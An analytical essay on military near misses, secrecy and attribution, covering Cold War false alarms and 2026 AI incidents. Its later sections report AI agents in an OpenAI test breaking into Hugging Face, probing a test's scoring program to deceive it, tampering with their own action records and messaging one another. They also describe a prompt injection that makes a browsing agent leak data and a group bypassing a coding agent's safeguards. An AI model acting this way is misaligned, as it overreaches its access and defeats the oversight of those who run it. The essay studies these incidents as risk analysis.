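People also act in haste without machines. A human pilot fired at a Patriot radar in 2003, and railway timetables pushed governments towards mobilisation in 1914. A machine with a firm rule against shooting first would at least not panic. It should be compared with real officers under stress, some of whom do much better than the rules they were given, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a Soviet missile warning to be false.

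Human supervision therefore works when the five steps can be finished before the rival's next irreversible act, when the system holds fire if the supervisor doesn't respond, and when the supervisor has some evidence from outside the system under review. The supervisor needn't catch every round. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that escalation thresholds depend on physical effects, not on whether a system uses AI, so an officer could miss a minute of jamming and still be in time to prevent gunfire. According to Eurasia Review, American checks in 1979 exposed a false missile warning in less than six minutes, which was fast enough for an intercontinental attack but would be far too slow for the boats. Automation gives supervisors more time only if it brings the warning forward by more than it speeds up the fighting, and if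 commanders leave the extra time for human review instead of using it to reply faster.

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, officials caught an AI error just in time. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays a CNN account based on four people familiar with the episode. An American special operations analyst gave a chatbot signals intelligence and public information about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to write the intelligence report. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at where the report had come from. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but nobody can verify that because it depends on what China would have done. The officials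 could still call off the operation because the troops had not yet reached the ship.

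## Why do near misses stay secret, and what does that do to estimates of risk?

The public knows about the chatbot that misread a Chinese ship's cargo only because four people described the episode to CNN. Earlier near misses came to light because someone talked or a researcher kept asking for the records. The best-documented ones concern fears of nuclear attack, and governments have had decades to release those records. Computers or sensors started most of these incidents, but none involved automated weapons responding to one another.

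| Event | Date | Date made public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data on American warning screens | 9 November 1979 | Within two days | Leaks and Pentagon briefings |
| First sign of a faulty American warning computer | 28 May 1980 | March 2012 | Declassified documents |
| Two alerts from the same computer | 3 and 6 June 1980 | From 6 June 1980 | Newspaper report, then a Senate inquiry |
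| Stanislav Petrov's satellite alarm | 26 September 1983 | 1993 or the late 1990s (accounts differ) | A retired general's memoir |
| Soviet fears during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 | November 1983 | By 1990 in outline; American review in October 2015 | A KGB defector, then a long fight for documents |
| Norwegian research rocket | 25 January 1995 | Within about a week | News reports |

The delays range from about a day to almost 32 years, so armed forces can't keep everything quiet. The American alerts that leaked within days had mobilized many people and aircraft. The alarm of 28 May 1980 lasted a few seconds and nobody scrambled anything, while Petrov's stayed inside the Soviet command system. Six cases can't prove that incidents involving fewer people stay secret longer, and the Soviet Union was much better than the United States at keeping officers silent. But if the pattern is real,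 near misses between the northern and southern patrols would seldom come out, because two uncrewed boats can break off a radar lock after nineteen seconds with nobody aboard to talk about it.

### What the first reports left out

Early disclosure can still be misleading. On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

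The day after the alert, Pentagon officials told reporters that staff had doubted it and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials, according to the press report excerpted in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). In December, NORAD briefers told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the start. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, however, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way.

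The date of one famous false alarm remains unsettled. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. In 2012 the archive dated this to November 1979. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, links it to 3 June 1980, when the first false missiles appeared at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. If he is right, the officials who said in November that they hadn't alerted top leaders may have been telling the truth.

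A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. About two minutes after that, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's direct feed from the satellites and radars used to detect such missiles showed none.

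The crews soon shut their engines down. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 200 from submarines.

Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible plan of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the officers took half an hour to close the incident. According to NORAD's chronology, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the information false.

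The senators wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people had prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig is more critical of those people. He sees no good reason why they called a higher-level conference about data they already disbelieved, and thinks they gave their checklists more weight than the sensor readings in front of them. Although the outcome supports the senators, the events of the half hour before it support Podvig, and a rival's automated sensors might have reacted to those events.

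### Reasons to stay silent

Any useful account of a near miss reveals how the system works. To explain why one of its boats nearly fired, the southern navy would have to publish what the boat's receiver can detect and the rules the boat follows, including the twenty-second limit. The northern navy could then exploit both. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but officials can use it to withhold far more than it justifies. Researchers once asked the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, for its files on Able Archer. According to History News Network, the agency refused to release them but sent a printout of a Wikipedia article, which it had reviewed, approved and stamped.

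Governments also fear looking weak. In November 1979 NATO members were debating whether to accept new American nuclear weapons in Europe, and the State Department briefed them so that Moscow could not use the false alarm to cast doubt on American control. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that its forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, meanwhile wrote in an internal memo that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him, but Washington did not tell the Soviet government this.

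Soviet officers in 1983 had career reasons to keep quiet. Petrov was commanding the bunker that checked warnings from a new set of satellites when they indicated first one American missile and eventually five. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the probable cause as sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, at an angle that occurs near the equinox. Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He later believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat because they would otherwise have had to admit that somebody had rushed flawed hardware into service.

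That is Petrov's own account, but others are consistent with it. His superiors reprimanded him for faulty documentation, according to the Arms Control Association. The Independent reports that he didn't tell even his wife, who believed he was a pilot until a Pravda journalist came to the door. Petrov was afraid that someone was testing him, so he told her the man was lying. The Independent links the disclosure to a general's memoir in the late 1990s, while The Moscow Times dates the end of the secrecy to 1993. The earlier date is more likely because Petrov's wife died in 1997, so a journalist must have known the story by then.

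The people who built the Soviet satellites had as much to lose from a frank report as the officers did. A private arms company has a similar reason to avoid a frank report on a malfunction if it hopes to sell the next version of the system.

### Events that nobody counts

Some near misses stay unknown even when nobody hides them. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of occasions when a computer or communications line sent out false information. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such errors might happen two or three times a year. In the one on 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for about six seconds, and at around the same time a reserve command post in Maryland briefly saw 9,000. NORAD started a technical investigation, but no command post called a conference. The public didn't learn about the event until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012.

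People tend to treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked participants, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third escaped ruin from a flaw only through good luck. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the manager of the success, and well above the manager of the failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

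In another of their experiments, participants themselves chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Everyone was given the same odds of damage, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed felt the risk was smaller and were more willing to drive.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in a 2012 study of hurricanes and oil drilling that the effect of a near miss depended on how people understood it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur became less cautious, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. How officers write up an incident therefore matters, because "The supervisor stopped the burst as intended" and "the boat came within a second of firing" could describe the same incident. But the experiments did not test officers commanding warships, and an officer who has just come close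 to killing people may need no help seeing the danger.

Scott Sagan, the political scientist who documented accidents with American nuclear forces, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that obstacles within organisations make it hard for them to learn from accidents. The causes of an accident are often unclear, so each department can choose the explanation that suits it. Leaders under criticism prefer to blame an operator or a component. Junior staff who expect to be blamed report less, and secrecy prevents one command from learning about another's mistakes.

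He applied this to NORAD. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, the false warnings were symptoms of more serious problems in the design of the command system, but defence officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a person who had put in the wrong tape. Before November 1979, NORAD had recognised that testing on a live warning computer was a problem and had asked for a separate one, but did not get it because money was short. In March 1980 its commander assured the Air Force that stringent safeguards would prevent a repetition, but ten weeks later a different fault caused the next false warning.

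Sagan's case isn't conclusive. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had learned something from the November alarm, and it eventually got the separate test computer. His critics could fairly say that large organisations learn this way, slowly and after some embarrassment. But both improvements followed alarms that had reached the newspapers, so it is unclear how much would have changed if the alarms had stayed secret.

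### When each side has half the story

Some near misses can be seen only by comparing two countries' records. Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise that simulated the transition to nuclear war. Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior members of Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of the exercise.

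NATO knew only part of this at the time. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, knew that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, but wrote that the absence of flying "could always be explained". On 9 November, photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. By then the standdown had lasted a week, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

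American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. But a presidential advisory board wrote in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", a finding that stayed secret until 2015, as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports. If the board was right, NATO had taken part in a near miss without knowing it.

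The record of the November 1979 alarm is also missing its Soviet half. Brezhnev complained after the American press had reported the alarm, and it is still unclear whether Soviet sensors had already picked up the American alert. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers who saw such an alert might raise their own, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. The journalists were asking about the round gain from the jamming example, but the Pentagon knew at most its own k.

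### Were the famous cases as close as people say?

Secrecy also makes it easier to exaggerate near misses. Podvig commends Petrov's decision but does not believe it prevented a nuclear war. He argues that Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. At least three levels of command stood between the satellite operators and any decision, and one of them would almost certainly have recognised the alarm as false. By contrast, Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought the Soviet leadership expected an attack in 1983 and would have retaliated if officers had told it that one had begun.

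Historians also disagree about Able Archer. Drawing on Warsaw Pact archives, Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet bloc intelligence understood the exercise and that its leaders did not expect an attack that November. The phrase "to varying degrees" in the archive's own summary is consistent with much of his argument. A general may order aircraft armed as a precaution while thinking an attack very unlikely.

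The Norwegian rocket is open to similar doubts. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, because the Russian foreign ministry had failed to pass on the scientists' notice of the launch. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. Within minutes, though, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The incident is a strong example of a lost message, but it is weaker evidence that war was close, since relations with the West were fairly good and a single rocket would have been an odd way to start a war.

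An estimate will overstate the danger if it counts all these cases as narrow escapes, and will miss some narrow escapes if it leaves out events like 28 May. Better records would help with both errors.

### What AI adds

An investigator can usually read a fixed rule in the code and see why it fired. To explain what a learned recognition program did, the investigator needs the exact sensor readings, the version of the program and the thresholds in force at the time. A small boat may not store all of this data, and what it does store may be lost if it sinks. In a headquarters, an officer may have asked a language model for advice without saving the question. Asking again doesn't show what the officer was told, because the same model can answer the same question differently.

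NORAD's engineers had direct access to their computer but could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, reported this to President Carter in July 1980, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Podvig imagines the same night with an AI system generating the assessment on SAC's screen. SAC's officers could still phone NORAD, but the call might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment.

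The armed force may also depend on a supplier to explain the failure. If a navy licenses its recognition program, the company may treat the program's training data and inner workings as trade secrets, and the navy can investigate only as far as the contract allows. The company might have seen the same failure at another customer and promised not to mention it. Officials can lift military secrecy, but disclosing that earlier failure would require both the company and the other customer to agree, and the company may be bidding for more work.

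AI can also make near misses easier to document and harder to keep secret. Software can record every reading and reply, which no watch officer could do, and one unhappy engineer can copy the file. A well-kept log from the southern boat would be far better evidence than the memories of the tired people who staffed SAC's command post in 1980. Whether such logs exist depends mostly on what navies put in their contracts.

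Two civilian cases from 2026 illustrate how long disclosure can take even without a military rival to hide from. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, and Google confirmed this in September, after a press report. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but Australia did not learn of it until 10 September. The delays were between two and five months. They suggest that private ownership alone won't make disclosure quick, though some of the delay may have come from working out what had happened, and neither case is evidence of how weapons behave.

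### How much do hidden events change the estimate?

Suppose that three near misses between rival automated forces become public over ten years. If only a fifth of such events come out, there were fifteen in total. Suppose also that each had a 1% chance of ending in war, independently of the others. The chance of at least one war in the decade would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, if only the public events had happened. With all fifteen, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, so secrecy hides most of the risk in this example.

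The weak point is the fixed 1%, which is an assumption. The twelve hidden events are themselves evidence about it, because every one of them ended peacefully. A standard way to use that evidence is to ask how high the chance of war per event, p, could have been before an unbroken run of peaceful endings became really surprising. Statisticians often set "surprising" at a 5% chance, which gives a 95% upper bound:

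(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With three near misses, the upper bound on the chance that a near miss leads to war is 63%, and with fifteen it falls to 18%. Counting the hidden events therefore makes near misses look more common but each one less dangerous, and the two effects cancel in the estimate of yearly risk. Ten years without a war limit that yearly risk to about 26%, whether there were three near misses or fifteen.

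| | 3 events in ten years | 15 events in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Ten-year risk at a fixed 1% per event | 3% | 14% |
| 95% upper bound on the risk per event, given no war | 63% | 18% |
| The same bound expressed per year | 26% | 26% |

An upper limit of 26% a year is too high to be reassuring, and ten years without war are too few to give a much lower one. Which row matters depends on how the 1% was estimated. If engineers calculated it from how the system works, for example from how often a supervisor misses the deadline when a boat is about to fire, then twelve more events mean more risk. If it comes from the fact that none of the known cases led to war, the newly discovered cases should lower it.

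The hidden events may also be more or less dangerous than the public ones. The quick leaks of 1979 and 1980 suggest that the most conspicuous events come out first, which would leave the milder ones hidden. If the twelve hidden events carried a risk of only 0.1% each, the ten-year total would be about 4%, slightly more than for the public events alone. But governments have the strongest motive to hide the worst cases. If the hidden events carried a risk of 3% each, the total would be about 33%.

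Near misses that ended peacefully are evidence of resilience only while the conditions that produced those endings persist. In June 1980, officers had several minutes to compare NORAD's numbers with the sensor data. Fifteen peaceful endings under such conditions would be weak evidence of how a sixteenth event would end if software responded within two seconds.

The definition of an event can matter more than secrecy does. In the eighteen months to June 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's count, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four of the 147 led to a higher-level threat assessment. The command posts never convened the final kind of conference, which would have brought in the president. At least one of the four cases involved real missiles, which a Soviet submarine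 force had fired in training, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Those ICBM false alarms?* described the 147 as false alarms. Depending on what counts as a near miss, an analyst could honestly report a rate of 98 a year, fewer than three, or none. The first rate is about 37 times the second, a much larger difference than the factor of five for secrecy.

### The missing causes

Secrecy may distort estimates of risk less than one would expect, but it does keep engineering knowledge from spreading. The investigators of the June 1980 false warnings found a failed chip, but they also learned that NORAD's staff could not see what their own computer was sending to the other posts. NORAD gave the staff a display that showed this, and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers left at zero. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with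 the direct sensor feed before sending crews to their bombers, at least under most conditions.

Anyone designing a warning network could use that list, and so could the designers of the two patrols' software today. It became public because the June alarms had leaked and a Senate committee had asked questions. The Soviet Union had apparently had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s, before NORAD's test data reached the live screens. If American engineers had known about it, they might have taken more interest in a separate test computer. Aviation has reporting schemes for passing such lessons between competitors, but rival armed forces mostly learn of each other's accidents through leaks.

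Secrecy also makes a partial explanation look complete. On 3 June every false number that officers reported consisted of twos and zeros, which is what a chip that replaced zeros with twos would produce. But the alarm on 28 May had shown the reserve command post 9,000 missiles, and the Pentagon's screen showed six on 6 June. Podvig points out that the faulty chip doesn't quite account for either figure. For 32 years hardly anyone outside the government knew about the 28 May alarm, so hardly anyone could ask whether the chip explained the 9,000.

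## Why is it becoming harder to tell who acted and whether it was meant?

In June 1980 NORAD's engineers knew that the false warnings came from their own computer. If gunfire hits a northern patrol boat at night, the northern navy knows less. It has to establish which machine or software acted, who controlled it, and whether that party intended the act. A radar track may tie the shots to a particular southern boat, but an intruder could have been controlling that boat. Even if the southern navy was in control, perhaps no officer there intended the shots, because the boat fires automatically after a twenty-second radar lock.

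*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly separates the questions of whose system acted in a cyber operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and does not treat an answer to one as proof of the others. It cites the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, tracing an operation to a government's computers is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state is responsible. Finding out who commanded a deployment is still easier than establishing intent, since an admiral who ordered a patrol may not have ordered the shot fired during it.

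### How autonomy weakens the evidence

Investigators identify a weapon from its wreckage, serial numbers and sensor tracks. Wreckage is less informative when the weapon contains commercial parts, such as the Nvidia modules in the Zaporizhzhia drones, which are of a kind on general sale.

Shared AI models could also make it harder to tell who carried out a cyberattack. Analysts distinguish hacker groups partly by their preferred tools and methods, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that this could become much harder once the groups all use AI agents. The researchers had agents imitate five known groups, including APT28, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, and tested them against AI defenders. All five ran on the same agent framework, which would partly explain any similarity between them. But real attackers may also settle on the same few agents if those are the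 best available.

Investigators usually try to prove who controlled a drone by tracing its command link, such as a radio signal, back to an operator. A drone that chooses its own target after launch doesn't need this link, so there is nothing to intercept. Investigators then have to rely on the launch site, purchase records and any data that survives in the drone's memory. An attacker can also hijack a rival's system or imitate it by copying its radio identity.

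AI agents can be hijacked in a simpler way. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and begins to send out private data. The victim sees the suspicious requests but not whose agent made them, and the agent's owner never asked for them.

Intent is the hardest to prove. Investigators look for orders, intercepted conversations and signs of preparation, but an autonomous system may well have been given an order that doesn't mention the act. A ministry could tell its agents to shut down a particular port, or it could tell them only to slow the rival's mobilisation, and the agents might then pick the port themselves. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sorts AI-run operations into five levels by how specifically a person set the goal, and finds that existing monitoring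 tools do not record this. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that if several agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers.

Observers may then assume a motive. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes people as predisposed to see intention where there is none, and the language models in Payne's wargames treated each other's accidents as deliberate.

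A denial from the southern government would be weak evidence, because a guilty government would deny the attack too. Suppose northern analysts think there is a 50% chance that the southern navy attacked on purpose. They expect a denial 95% of the time if the navy did and 100% of the time if it did not. A denial would lower the chance only to 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49%.

Suppose a northern spy in the southern cabinet reports that ministers believe their denial. If the boats had crews, this would be good evidence that no southern boat had fired, because a crew would normally have reported it. With autonomous boats, it shows only that the ministers did not intend the attack, because one of their boats may have fired without anyone in the capital knowing.

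### How OpenAI discovered its own attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack.

| Date | What happened | What the companies knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack is at its height | OpenAI does not know that its agents are involved |
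| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | An autonomous AI system did it, but the model and operator are unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI writes to Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI still does not suspect its agents |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its systems | OpenAI sees no link with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
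| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | The operator is now public knowledge |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | The agents' motives are clearer |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the model behind the attack could have been either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Neither was correct, because OpenAI was running the models itself, with reduced safeguards, in an internal test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agents were so sophisticated, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He was right, but in a military crisis the same reasoning would lead a state to suspect its most advanced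 rival, whether or not that rival was responsible.

The alert of 19 July concerned activity that had played no part in the attack. According to OpenAI, staff who followed it up found files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed to OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. The same account and the name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) places the discovery at the point when OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack.

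The server's name alone would have been weak evidence, since an outsider could have broken into the server and attacked from there. The credentials were much stronger evidence, because two investigations had independently found the same ones. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account of an outside test system involved in the attack, according to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An unknown third party had set up that system and named it after an existing project.

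On 4 July, a week before the attack peaked, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server. The company revoked the stolen credentials and deleted messages the agents had left for one another, but it later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. An operator can therefore know that its agents are misbehaving in one place without knowing what they are doing elsewhere.

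The agents' motives took longest to establish. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. But METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had asked to investigate, reported in August that the agents could already produce answers, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. The agents had also tampered with the records of their own actions.

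It is still unclear what OpenAI itself intended. There is no sign that it wanted the attack, and it had little to gain from one, but much of the evidence comes from the company. Redwood Research believes that redactions removed important information from the published review, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, which would be the most direct evidence of what it asked them to do.

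### Nine days in a military crisis

Nine days passed between 11 July and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. In 1940, Britain took one night to retaliate for the stray bombs on London. With the same nine-day delay, a government that responded as quickly as Britain to a cyberattack on its ports or power stations would act more than a week before the attacker knew what its own system had done.

Honest messages sent in the meantime could make things worse. OpenAI's letter of 17 July was an ordinary enquiry from a worried customer. If the southern government sent the northern one a similar letter six days after the shooting, asking whether southern ships were in danger too, northern ministers would probably take it for mockery or a cover story.

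The companies also had an easy case to resolve. Hugging Face published its disclosure within days, which is how OpenAI heard of the break-in, and then told OpenAI which credentials it had replaced. A navy would probably have kept both facts secret to avoid revealing what it could detect. OpenAI risked embarrassment and perhaps legal trouble by admitting responsibility. A government that discovers its own agents are responsible could risk a missile strike by admitting it, and may say nothing.

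Even a government dealing with a company at home may struggle to find out what happened. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a developer that the state had funded, but the officials still depended on what the developer chose to tell them.

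OpenAI's agents had no instruction to harm anybody. Just Security warns that the stakes could be much higher if a government lost control of agents it had sent to attack real targets. The government would also find it harder to disown those agents, because it would have a known motive.

### Advice that depends on the culprit

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which RAND put American players in a crisis without telling them who had caused it. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 people playing the president's senior security advisers.

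The crisis began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks were reported in other countries. The participants considered three possible culprits: China, terrorists and an AI agent outside anyone's control. Their advice depended on which was responsible. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they would recommend a broad coalition that ideally included China. If it was an uncontrolled AI agent, they would recommend urgent cooperation with China to lock down networks.

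The participants saw that they couldn't prepare to fight China while asking for its help. They therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised.

In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and seizing factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives. All four groups now wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also considered it vital to cooperate with other countries, including China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis. A government that had spent the previous week mobilising near Taiwan would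 have struggled to get that cooperation.

The new information identified the software but not who had built or released it. Participants wanted fast ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

The exercise shows how much advice can depend on attribution. It does not show how long attribution takes, because the organisers supplied a definite answer after one imaginary week. Real officials would more likely receive a probability and have to decide how high it needed to be. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and one of the four groups included only one of them.

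A newer CSIS exercise deals only with intent. On 21 July 2026, members of two congressional committees played the United States in an imagined 2027 Taiwan crisis. Their opponent was CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Both sides divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software. The attacker broke through wherever it had at least three more tokens than the defender.

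In the game's first move, Red Kraken disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. CSIS argues that such a disruption could keep leaders busy working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. The game counted tokens and did not measure how anyone read China's intentions, so the point about delay is CSIS's interpretation. The players also knew whom they faced. If the attacker had been unknown, investigators working at Hugging Face's pace would not even have identified it before the ports reopened.

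### The drones over Denmark

When people report objects in the sky, investigators may fail to establish that any machine was there. On 22 September 2025 Copenhagen Airport suspended flights for several hours after people reported objects in its airspace. Other Danish airports and the air force's main fighter base stopped operations after similar reports over the next few days. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the incidents the most serious hybrid attacks so far on the country's critical infrastructure, but did not say who was behind them. Russia denied involvement.

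Copenhagen's police interviewed witnesses and reviewed video and data on air and ship traffic, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). After nine months they could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been at the airport. They closed the case with no suspects, as Jeppesen and Rasmussen (2026) report in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*.

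At the time, the police said a "capable" actor was probably responsible. EFE's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026) quotes their chief inspector, Søren Thomassen, as admitting that they had not made their reservations clear enough. Police elsewhere in Denmark did not confirm a drone in any of more than 7,000 reported incidents either, and said they had lacked suitable equipment.

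The Danish armed forces reached a firmer conclusion about their own sites, finding from soldiers' observations and technical data that drones had flown over military installations several times that September. They did not say who had sent the drones. The defence chief, Michael Hyldgaard, said he had no proof but thought people could draw the conclusion from everything together. He described the incidents as part of a hybrid war against Denmark and the West. A pattern like the one he described can be reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the reasoning becomes circular if each unexplained sighting counts as evidence for the next.

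The rest of Europe had a similar problem. Munich Airport shut overnight in early October after several drone sightings (Schrader, 2025, *Mysterious drones that officials can’t explain keep shutting down Europe’s airports*). In November, Euronews (2025) reported 192 drone disturbances at German airports that year, up from 141 the year before. Some of the increase could be real, and some could come from people watching the sky more closely.

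The Dutch newspaper Trouw examined about 60 reports of drone incidents from 11 countries between August and November 2025. It found four that involved confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). In those cases, NATO aircraft had shot the drones down or investigators had recovered debris. The other reports may include Russian drones, other people's drones and objects that weren't drones. Nothing in the Danish case shows that any drone was autonomous, but an autonomous drone might not have sent any radio signals, which would have left the police with even less to find.

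### Where better evidence helps

AI and good records can also make attribution faster. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The analysis was very good at establishing what the attacking software had done, but it did not reveal who controlled the software.

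The victim of an attack can't see the account behind the agent, so finding the controller often requires help from the company that runs the model. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link the attack to the account. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the phrase to its model, and the company finds the account by searching its logs for the short period when this happened. A hostile operator could filter out odd phrases, so the researchers also hide signals in details that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and layout of a web page. In their tests, detection was near-perfect when operators did not try to evade it and good when they did.

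The method identifies an account, which could be stolen, and does not work for agents running entirely on their operator's own computers. A cautious armed force would probably run its agents that way. Chocron and colleagues also concede that agents are no more anonymous than human attackers and that ordinary investigative methods can solve individual cases. They expect investigators to run short of time as incidents multiply. In a military crisis, investigating even one incident might take too long.

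Investigators can sometimes use logs to identify a controller who is trying to hide. In November 2025, according to Just Security, Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty targets. The agent did most of the work autonomously, but Anthropic could examine its activity because it ran on the company's service. The group had also bypassed the agent's safeguards, which is evidence of intent because it is hard to do by accident. Outsiders cannot verify much of this because the logs belong to Anthropic.

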